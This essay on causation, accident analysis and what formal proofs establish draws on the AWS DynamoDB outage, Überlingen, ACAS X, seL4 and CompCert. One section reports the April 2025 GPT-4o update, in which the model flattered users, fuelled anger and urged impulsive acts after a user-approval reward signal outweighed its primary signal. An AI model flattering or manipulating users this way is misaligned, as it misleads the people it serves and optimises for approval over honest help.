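NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) now tells hospitals to explore several interacting contributory factors instead of looking for a root cause. It also advises them to put fewer resources into repeat investigations where they already understand those factors, and more into improvements. The change shows how far the critics have persuaded health officials, but it does not establish that the new method makes patients safer.

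### What makes something a cause?

When an accident has several contributing factors, investigators still need a way to decide what counts as one. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a test in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down without other conditions, such as flammable material nearby. Together they were enough to start the fire, but the other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit. The house could also have caught fire in some other way. Mackie called a cause like the short circuit an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

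The operator's lapse in Utrecht is an INUS condition. It is not enough to cause the failure by itself, but it is a necessary part of {A, B}, which is sufficient for the failure but not necessary, since a power cut would also cause it. The definition also fits Hendrycks and Woodside's example of smoking and cancer. Smoking may be part of a sufficient combination, perhaps with certain genes, and a fault tree can represent combinations. Cancer is difficult to analyze this way because nobody can list all the combinations, and chance may decide some cases whatever the list contains.

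Mackie's definition leaves open what caused a failure when two sufficient conditions occur together. Suppose the public and the operator both miss the fish during a power cut. The lock would still have stayed shut if any one of these three events had not happened. Someone who asks of each event whether the failure would have happened without it will conclude that none of them caused the failure.

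The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause* that deals with such cases. The analyst writes an equation for each part of the system, then sets some parts to different values and recalculates the rest. The definition exists in three versions. In the most recent, a set of events is an actual cause of a failure under these conditions:

1. The events and the failure all happened.
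2. Changing the events would have prevented the failure, if necessary with some other parts of the system held as they actually were.
3. No smaller set of events would pass the same test.

In the power cut, {A, C} and {B, C} are both actual causes, because undoing either pair would have let the lock open. The two earlier versions also let the analyst suppose that other events had not happened, so each of the three events counts as a cause by itself. Caltais and colleagues prove that, under these earlier versions, every event in every minimal cut set that occurred is an actual cause. Cook's many small failures would therefore all be causes of the accident. However, finding the causes is NP-complete for two of the three versions, which means no known method does it quickly for every tree.

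The answer can also depend on how someone draws the tree. Another engineer might draw two routes for an alert, one through the public and one through the operator. Each route fails if the power is off or the person on that route misses the fish, and the lock stays shut if both routes fail. This tree gives the same result as the original for every combination of A, B and C. Now suppose the power is off and the public miss the fish, but the operator is watching. In the original tree, the public's lapse is not a cause, because {A, B} did not occur. In the new tree, the earliest version of the definition allows the analyst to imagine that the power was on but the operator's route had failed anyway. The public's lapse would then have made the difference, so it counts as a cause.

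Caltais and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage, since the intermediate parts of a tree represent real subsystems that people can change. But it is a problem for an inquiry that must name the cause, because two engineers with equally correct trees may name different causes.

Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of degree in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). An event's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. Suppose eleven people vote and a candidate wins 11–0. One voter's choice would be decisive only if the vote were 6–5, so five others would have to switch. So *k* is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, *k* is 0 and each of the six majority voters has a responsibility of 1, the highest possible. Degrees of responsibility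 don't have to add up to 1, so several contributing factors can each score 1 without any of them being the root cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, an AI model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, on 29 April, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum. This was close to naming a root cause. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account that named more causes.

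OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

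Changes that are harmless one at a time can cause a failure together. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal rates a frank answer 4 points above a flattering one, while user feedback rates the flattering answer 5 points higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the frank answer wins by 3.2 to 1. A change that moves 15 percentage points of weight to user feedback leaves the frank answer ahead, by 2.6 to 1.75. If another change moves 15 points more, the weights are equal and the flattering answer wins by 2.5 to 2. Either change would pass a test by itself. Reversing either would fix the problem, so each has a responsibility of 1. With a third change of the same size, reversing one would no longer be enough, and each would have a responsibility of 1/2.

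OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI chose to trust the good results over the testers' unease and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

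A fault tree can represent much of this. The update reached the public because the changes combined to make the model sycophantic, *and* no required test measured sycophancy, *and* OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts. OpenAI's account supports Cook's view that several things have to go wrong together, but the company was responsible for the release and published the account a week after it. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". To find out how much each contributed, the company could have trained versions of the model with different changes left out, but the account reports no such trials. Testing every combination would take 8 versions for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

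### What the Boolean picture leaves out

Fault trees can represent failures that have many causes, so the lack of a single root cause does not by itself rule out formal analysis. Other features of complex systems are bigger obstacles.

Some causes come in degrees. An event in a fault tree either happens or does not, but the weight of a reward signal can take any value. In the invented example, nothing breaks at the point where the flattering answer starts to win. Mathematics can handle this kind of cause when a formula links the weights to the behaviour. In the example, the frank answer wins exactly when the primary signal has more than five-ninths of the weight. Nobody had such a formula for the real GPT-4o. Sycophancy is also a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much of it counts as a failure before anyone can prove that a model will not fail in this way.

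Causes can also depend on one another. The doorbell calculation multiplied 0.01 by 0.01, which is correct only if the two lapses are independent. If muddy water hides the fish from both the public and the operator, the lapses are more likely to occur together. If the operator misses the fish half the time when the public miss them, the probability of both lapses is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and the lock fails about 46 times as often as originally calculated. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations often multiply small probabilities for individual components in this way and then ignore the risk, which gives them a false sense of control.

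The GPT-4o update had a dependence of this kind. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training and also used such ratings to judge the update in its trial with users. A model trained to please users is more likely to pass a test of whether users are pleased, so that test was a poor safeguard against this fault.

Engineers can include a dependence in the analysis if they know about it. *Reliability Modeling and Analysis of Communication Networks* (2016) describes *dynamic fault trees*, which have extra gates for failures that matter only in a certain order, for spare parts, and for components that fail because another has failed. Even when the dependence is unknown, engineers can put an upper bound on the probability of failure. Two lapses together cannot be more likely than one of them alone, so the probability that the lock stays shut is at most 0.01 + 0.00001, or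 0.01001, however closely the lapses are linked. This bound is about 91 times as high as the figure for independent lapses, and it may be too high to be useful.

Leaving an event out of the tree is a more serious problem. If the lock's motor jams once in a thousand times and nobody thought to include that event, the real risk is about ten times the calculated one, even though every step of the calculation is correct. Jahanian points out that events in a fault tree combine as they do only because the analyst defines them that way. Kroll and colleagues similarly say that safety analysis in general can easily assume a narrower range of behaviour than the real system is capable of.

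They also argue that people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster but, for organisational, political or financial reasons, did not act. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was closer to a known hazard that people didn't act on than to an event nobody imagined. So part of the problem of unlisted events is getting organisations to use what their staff already know, which is easier than foreseeing everything.

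### Failures with one correctable fault

Critics of root causes can overstate their case. Cook wrote that single failures are not enough for a catastrophe, but the doorbell tree contains {C}, a minimal cut set with one member, and real systems can contain such weak points too. Engineers call them *single points of failure* and look for them because they are often easy to correct. An investigator who blamed the power supply after a power cut would be right, and giving the lock a backup battery would be an effective remedy. If the battery failed once in a hundred times, independently of the mains, the probability of losing all power would fall from one in 100,000 to one in ten million.

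Some practitioners also defend root cause analysis. *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter article answering the medical critics, insisted that the method was not dead. Peerally and colleagues themselves call it promising and want better-trained investigators to carry it out.

Both sides can cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. At the televised hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that a rubber seal, the O-ring, failed in the cold. A seal that worked at low temperatures would presumably have prevented that explosion. Kroll and colleagues regard the seal as only the immediate cause, because some people at NASA and its contractors had known of the risk. They cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found that conditions inside and around NASA had obscured safety concerns, including some unrelated to the seal. Changing how NASA handled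 warnings might therefore have removed dangers that no investigator had yet identified, as well as the known danger that replacing the seal would remove.

OpenAI responded to the sycophancy problem at both levels. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. A test with the power to block a launch would probably have stopped this one if it had been in place in April. The company also committed to blocking launches when testers find a model's behaviour worrying, even if the measurements look good, because it expects its tests to miss some problems. Both remedies depend on there being a fault in the model or the process. Kroll and colleagues, citing the engineer Nancy Leveson, note that accidents can also happen when no component has failed.

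## Why do systems fail when every part works as specified?

In December 1999 NASA lost the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander during its descent. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the landing legs shook enough as they unfolded for their sensors to register a touchdown while the craft was still high above the ground. The software kept that signal in memory and probably shut down the engines about 40 metres up. Leveson uses the loss as an example of an accident in which no component failed. The legs unfolded, the sensors detected a jolt, and the software met its requirements. But those requirements were written as if a touchdown signal always meant the craft had landed, when unfolding the legs could also produce one.

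### Proofs that rely on other parts

Engineers can rarely prove anything useful about a part without assuming something about its surroundings. They might prove, for example, that a tank will not burst as long as the pump never delivers more than 10 bar of pressure. If someone else proves that the pump never delivers more than 8 bar, the two proofs together show that the tank will not burst. If the pump can deliver 12 bar, the proof about the tank is still correct, but it no longer shows that the tank is safe. Computer scientists call this way of combining proofs *assume-guarantee reasoning*. It lets them verify a large system in pieces, provided that they match every assumption in one proof with a guarantee from another.

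Matching is harder when two parts rely on each other. Suppose two computers each display a number. Both start at 0, and every second each computer copies the number that the other displayed a second earlier. An engineer can prove that the first computer shows 0 as long as the second has shown 0 up to then, and vice versa. The two proofs can be combined without circular reasoning, even though each assumes what the other establishes, because the combined argument is an induction over time. Both computers start at 0, and each responds only to what the other has already displayed, so neither can be the first to change. Both therefore always show 0.

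The same two computers also satisfy the claim that each will eventually show 1 if the other does. This doesn't prove that either will show 1, since both keep showing 0 forever. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport used almost the same example in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995). Computer scientists call claims that something bad never happens *safety* properties and claims that something good eventually happens *liveness* properties. Circular assumptions can support safety properties under the conditions above. Proving a liveness property also requires showing that one of the parts will act first.

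This refines Hendrycks and Woodside's point about loops of cause and effect. A system with a loop can sometimes still be proved to stay within its limits, but the loop can cause trouble if something outside the model pushes the system past those limits. If someone changes one of the two displays to 1, the computers pass the 1 back and forth for ever, although both are still copying correctly.

### A service that stays down

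Real computer services can get stuck in a similar way. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes *metastable failures*, drawing on years of experience with services that run on many computers at once. In these failures, a temporary shock pushes a service into a bad state that sustains itself after the shock ends.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. The programs that send the requests each send a second copy if no answer arrives in time. If the service stalls briefly, they all send second copies, and 1,400 requests arrive every second. After the stall, the service again handles 1,000 requests a second, so its queue grows by 400 a second. After ten minutes the queue holds 240,000 requests, and a new one has to wait four minutes. By then its sender has stopped waiting and sent the second copy, so the rate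 stays at 1,400. The service is working at full capacity but answers almost no requests in time.

Once the service stalls, it can recover only if original requests fall below 500 a second. At 450, the doubled load is 900, which is below the service's capacity of 1,000, so the queue shrinks and the stall ends. Between 500 and 1,000 original requests a second, the service runs well until something disturbs it. Nobody could tell from its normal performance that 700 is dangerous and 450 is not. If clients send up to four copies of a request, the limit falls to 250.

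The service and its clients each behave sensibly. The service would answer promptly if the clients stopped resending requests, and the clients would stop if it answered promptly. This liveness argument is circular, so it doesn't prove that the system will recover. A specification that only requires an eventual answer would not reveal the problem either, because every request does get one.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched published incident reports from many organisations to find out how common such failures are (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*). According to slides by Huang (2022), they searched more than 600 reports and found 21 metastable failures. The failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and repeated requests sustained more than half of them. Organisations choose which incidents to publish, so these figures do not give a reliable rate, but they suggest that metastable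 failures are uncommon and long.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), welcomed the 2021 work but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well (Brooker, 2021). This is encouraging for supporters of proof, because control engineers have long used mathematics to analyse feedback.

### Fourteen hours at AWS

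A failure at AWS, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted services for more than fourteen hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*. The failure began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns a numerical address.

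AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company keeps its directory entries up to date. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations so that one can fail without stopping the work. An Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one, then applies it to one address after another. When it has finished, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. On the night of 19 October, these steps happened in an unlucky order:

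1. One Enactor fell far behind while the Planner produced many newer plans.
2. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest plans and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address.
4. The second Enactor deleted that plan because it was so old, and the main address disappeared from the directory.

Each mechanism depended on an assumption about the others. The check was good enough if an Enactor applied its plan soon afterwards, and deleting very old plans was harmless if they were not in use. Both assumptions were usually true. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained that each address has a lock that only one Enactor can hold at a time, and that the slow Enactor had failed to get it several times in a row. The engineers had considered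 that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, but never one as old as this.

However, the code also had a fault. Every update recorded the previous plan so that staff could return to it, and the code failed when that plan no longer existed. This blocked all further updates, and engineers had to repair the directory by hand. Howard thought the outage would still have been very large without this fault, but would have ended quickly.

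His team had deliberately avoided one circular dependency. Other AWS services use DynamoDB to manage such locks, but a system meant to rescue DynamoDB could not rely on it, so the team stored the lock in DNS. Another circular dependency remained, because many of the tools for repairing the directory required a working Enactor, and the Enactor had broken.

AWS restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the failure began. Much of the remaining disruption came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program keeps a lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it regularly. Leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When it returned, the program had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out, and it queued more. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". At 4:14 a.m., engineers began restricting incoming work and restarting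 some of the machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28. This fits the definition of a metastable failure, though AWS does not use that term, because the overload continued after the original fault was gone and ended only when people intervened.

The backlog then delayed the network settings for new virtual servers. Some servers went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed automatic health checks even when the machines behind them were healthy. Machines dropped out of service after one check and came back after the next. This switching overloaded the checking system, which triggered a safeguard that removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the safeguard, which brought the healthy machines back.

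### What AWS had modelled

AWS already had experience with formal methods. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by its engineers, described four years of work with TLA+, a language for writing exact descriptions of designs. A model checker explores every sequence of events that a description allows. The checker found a flaw in the way DynamoDB copied data between machines. The flaw could have lost customers' data, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. The shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps.

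AWS had not made such a model of the part that failed in 2025. *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a commentary on Howard's talk, reports that engineers built one in TLA+ after the outage and found that later changes to the original design had introduced the fault. A proof made when the system was new would therefore have been correct but would not have prevented the outage.

A model that engineers updated and checked with every change might well have caught the fault, and the 2015 article recommends using models in this way. People outside Amazon soon modelled the race too. Younas (2025) used a model checker to search all the orders in which two Enactors could act, and *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) built on his version. These modellers already knew which mechanisms to include, whereas an engineer working before the outage would have had to realise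 that the timing of deletions mattered. Still, existing methods were well able to find this half of the failure.

The collapse at EC2 is much harder to handle with formal methods. The 2015 article's main example of what formal specification is not good for is a slowdown that clients prolong by repeating their requests. Engineers could specify a maximum response time in TLA+, but a proof that the system meets it would have to assume limits that the underlying disks, networks and operating systems do not guarantee. According to the article, AWS knew of no feasible way to predict such behaviour in a real system.

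Progress since then has been slow. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a later review of the company's methods by Brooker and Desai, lists metastable failures among the most important causes of cloud outages. They report that AWS increasingly uses simulation to study these failures, but that the tools are "still in their early stages". They also note that many people still recommend retrying a request a fixed number of times, although engineers know the danger.

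### Why mismatched assumptions go unnoticed

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow named two features that make such failures hard to foresee and stop. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in which to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. A nuclear power station has both features, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, even if they are rare. The accidents he describes usually begin with several small component failures, so his theory does not require every part to work.

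Both features help explain the AWS outage. The DynamoDB team received hundreds of alarms, and although one pointed straight to the cause, the engineers took fifteen minutes to find it. The degree of coupling affected who suffered. Anyone who needed a new connection to DynamoDB in that region was cut off at once, but virtual servers already running carried on because they didn't need a current lease.

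Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no precise measure of either feature, and anyone can decide after an accident that the system must have been complex. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations also dispute that accidents are inevitable. Interactive complexity is the greater obstacle to proof. A model checker can handle a fast, rigid sequence of events, but only if someone has written down the interaction that triggers it.

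Perrow focused on how a system is built, while the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen was more concerned with how it changes. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he argued that workers look for ways to save effort and managers for ways to save money, and that both gradually push an organisation towards the boundary of safe operation. Because backup defences absorb the first mistakes, people may get no warning that they are close to that boundary. His examples included the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. People in different organisations had made separate decisions about the ship, the harbour, the timetable and the crew's duties, and nobody could see how these would combine.

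Drift of this kind can make a correct proof obsolete, because an assumption that was true when engineers checked it may later become false. The changes to DynamoDB's directory system had this effect, though nothing AWS has published shows that pressure to save money or effort caused them. Boeing's 737 MAX-8 is a clearer case of commercial pressure. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the airliner. The subsystem was different in the airliner, so the tanker's record did not show that it was safe there. Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

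Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Her model of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), compares a whole sociotechnical system to a thermostat, which switches the heating on and off, measures the result and has a built-in rule for how the room will respond. Similarly, a pilot, manager or regulator gives instructions, receives feedback and acts on assumptions about whatever they are trying to control. An accident happens when these instructions fail to keep the system within its safety limits, often because somebody's assumptions are wrong. Analysts therefore check whether each instruction could cause harm if it is missing, given in the wrong circumstances, given too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time. On Mars Polar Lander, the instruction to stop the engines probably came too early because the software had wrongly registered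 a landing.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies Leveson's approach to AI. He argues that safety can be understood only for a whole system, which includes an AI model, the software around it and the people and organisations that use it. A more reliable AI model is therefore not necessarily safer. Kroll and colleagues similarly consider high scores on safety benchmarks necessary but not enough.

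STAMP partly overlaps with formal verification. Its safety limits are specifications, and a controller's picture of the system is a model, so an engineer could try to prove that a set of instructions keeps an aircraft within its limits. But STAMP also covers managers and laws, which are much harder to formalise, and its analysis produces a list of dangers to deal with rather than a guarantee of safety.

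### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on both aircraft advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people on board died.

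Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev would have descended below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and the aircraft would have moved apart if the Tupolev had climbed. But the crews followed different plans, so the assumption each plan relied on about the other aircraft was false. The two TCAS units exchanged signals to make their advice compatible, but the controller received no information about that advice. In Leveson's terms, two controllers were directing one aircraft, and one of them had incomplete information.

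TCAS gave the advice that its design called for, but other parts of the system were not working normally that night. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual warning on the controller's screen. German investigators also found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The danger was already known from a near miss in Japan in January 2001, when one crew followed a mistaken instruction to descend while TCAS was advising them to climb, and the other aircraft was descending on the advice of its own TCAS. About a hundred people were injured. After Überlingen, the international rules made it clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise.

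### A proof about collision avoidance

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS. ACAS X takes its advice from a very large table, computed in advance, that covers combinations of the two aircraft's heights, vertical speeds and time until they meet. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) identifies the situations in which each piece of advice is safe and proves the result with the help of a computer. "Safe" here means that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

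The proof assumed that the other aircraft kept a straight course at a steady speed, and that the pilot who received the advice began to follow it within a set time and with at least a set acceleration. As a simplified example, suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same height and must pass at least 100 feet apart vertically. One pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, the advice must come at least 10.6 seconds or so before the aircraft meet. A pilot who takes ten seconds to react needs nearly 16 seconds' warning. If the other aircraft starts the same climb at the same moment, the two will stay at the same height however early the advice comes.

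Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe situations with the table as it stood at the time, and found situations in which its advice could lead to a collision. These counterexamples were valuable because testers could simulate many encounters without finding them. Some were not plain mistakes, because new advice a few seconds later can sometimes correct the earlier advice, and the team extended the proof to cover such sequences. In 2017 Kouskoulas and colleagues relaxed the assumptions further. Their model allowed aircraft to turn and change speed unpredictably, and covered advice coordinated between two aircraft, but they reported results for only part of the table.

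None of these proofs would have prevented the collision over Überlingen, because they apply only to crews who follow the advice. Widening the model to include pilots who may do anything would be a sound over-approximation, but no advice would then count as safe, since a pilot could always steer into the other aircraft. Engineers have to assume something about pilots, and someone else has to make that assumption true. The rule that pilots must obey TCAS helps by guaranteeing the assumption on paper, but how often crews follow the rule depends on training and trust.

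### Can feedback and human responses be modelled?

Supporters of formal methods can fairly reply that mathematics could, in principle, handle all of these cases. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) outlines a simple model of metastable failure that can predict whether a system has a state in which it would get stuck. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulation and uses a small but realistic example to show how an engineer could predict when a service is vulnerable. These predictions are forecasts rather than guarantees, and their accuracy depends on measurements of the real service. Brooker and Desai describe this kind of modelling as expensive and complex.

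Limiting a loop can be much easier than predicting it. In the earlier example, suppose clients may repeat at most one request in ten. With 700 original requests a second, the load can never exceed 770, so the service will catch up after a stall, whatever its cause. The design makes this proof short, as it did for the earlier controller that kept fifty machines within their power limit. After the outage, AWS announced similar limits. It would cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks and, in the system that distributes network settings, restrict incoming work according to the length of the queue. It was also preparing new tests of how EC2's lease manager recovers.

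So the reply is strongest where engineers can restrict how the parts affect one another, and weaker where they must first discover that a loop exists. AWS had no established procedure for the collapse of its lease manager, which suggests that its engineers had not expected it. People are harder to restrict than software, but they can act on things that a model leaves out. In the Japanese near miss, one of the pilots saw the other aircraft and avoided it.

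## What does a proof about a working system establish?

The proofs about ACAS X apply only when pilots follow its advice. Every proof about a system in use has similar limits, which are easier to find by tracing the steps from what people need to what happens in the world.

Suppose a hospital needs a pump that never gives a patient too much of a drug. Engineers turn this need into a specification that the pump must deliver no more than 10 millilitres an hour. A programmer writes code that sets how fast a motor pushes the plunger of a syringe. A *compiler* translates the code into instructions for a processor. When the processor carries them out, the motor turns and the drug reaches the patient.

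An engineer could prove that, whatever a nurse types in, a syringe pump's code never sets a speed that delivers more than 10 millilitres an hour. To convert speed into volume, the engineer needs a model of the syringe. If somebody fits a syringe 20% wider than the one in the model, the pump delivers 44% more at the same speed, because the volume grows with the square of the width. This is the model gap. If the pharmacy supplies the drug at double strength, the pump stays within its limit and the patient can still get a double dose. This is the requirement gap, because the engineer limited the volume of liquid when the hospital needed a limit on the amount of drug.

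*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds a third gap, the *evaluation gap*, which exists when a check accepts a program that violates its written requirements in some situation the model allows, usually because no test covered that situation. A proof closes this gap if the proof checker works, but it does not close the other two. The practical value of a proof therefore depends on how many failures come from errors that tests miss and how many come from a wrong model or specification.

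### An operating-system kernel

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof about a small kernel of the same name, written mostly in the programming language C. The proof shows that the C code never does anything its specification does not allow. As far as they knew, this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

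The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. For example, the abstract specification lets the kernel choose any program that is ready to run next, or none. A more detailed version requires it to run the highest-priority program first and let programs of equal priority take turns. The C code implements this rule using particular lists in memory. The team proved that every step of the C code matches a step that the detailed version allows, and that every step of the detailed version matches one that the abstract specification allows. Anyone proving something more about the kernel can therefore usually work with the abstract specification, which is about a third as long as the code.

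The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers all but the 1,200 or so that start it up. The proof has 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages by the count of the research group Trustworthy Systems. It took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Much of the work was finding more than 150 invariants and proving that every operation of the kernel preserves them. Nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and research, and the team expected the proof of a second kernel of this kind to take only six. AI theorem provers may reduce the effort further.

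Kernels usually consist of parts that depend heavily on one another, the kind of difficulty Hendrycks and Woodside describe. Klein and colleagues reduced this difficulty by designing their kernel to run on a single processor, respond to interruptions from devices only at a few chosen points, and avoid some features of C. The kernel was still fast, taking 224 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for a similar kernel. However, the team had not yet verified the fast version of the message-passing code. An existing kernel not designed for proof would have been much harder to verify.

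The proof assumes almost nothing about the other programs on the computer. Its model lets them do anything to the memory they can reach, so the guarantee covers malicious programs too. Modeling pilots this way was useless because they can always steer into another aircraft, but it works for programs because the kernel and the hardware limit what they can reach.

Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in it. Verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or make it insecure. The team also made about 500 changes to the two specifications while proving that they matched, and about half of these dealt with bugs in the design. So attempting a proof can expose mistakes in a specification as well as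 in code.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to be true for the guarantees to hold. The main assumptions are these:

- The hardware works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions.
- About 340 lines of hand-written processor instructions are correct (the figure is for ARM processors), and so is the code that starts the kernel.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved.
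- For the proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets, the model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The project's members know that the last assumption is false. The time one program takes to finish may reveal information to another, and the proof does not cover timing. The theorem is still correct, but it applies only to the channels in the model.

In 2009 the team also had to assume that the compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the kernel's machine code correctly implements its C code, which removes that assumption on the processors the proof covers. Further proofs can remove other assumptions one at a time, but some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. For example, the guarantee no longer applies if a cosmic ray changes a value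 in memory.

The seL4 project reports that its verified code has had no functional correctness defects in more than fifteen years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project is reporting on its own product, but the pattern is what one would expect if the proof works and its assumptions are the weak points. The project still runs hundreds of tests after every change, partly to check whether the specification describes what the developers intended, which the proof cannot show.

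Changing a proved system can require a lot of new proof work. One new operation took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Another change altered less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. A company that updates its software every week might therefore end up running code that the proof no longer covers. Later changes can introduce a fault into a design that used to work, as happened with DynamoDB's directory system.

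### A compiler

The best independent evidence for verified software comes from compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves exactly as the source program prescribes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers. They generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly at fault.

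"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports 325 bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Some bugs made the compiler crash, and others made it silently produce code that gave wrong answers. Every compiler tested had both kinds, including CompCert. One test program checked whether −1 is at most a value that is always 0 or 1. It is, but CompCert's code gave the opposite answer because it compared the two as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in the front end, which prepares a program for translation and which CompCert's proof did not cover.

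Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a number, enough for −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit, and CompCert generated an instruction containing −44,432. The error did no harm because it was caught by the assembler, the program that turns CompCert's output into machine code, which the proof did not cover.

Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six processor-years and could not make it produce wrong code. They found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it faster, though they found some in that stage of all the other compilers they tested.

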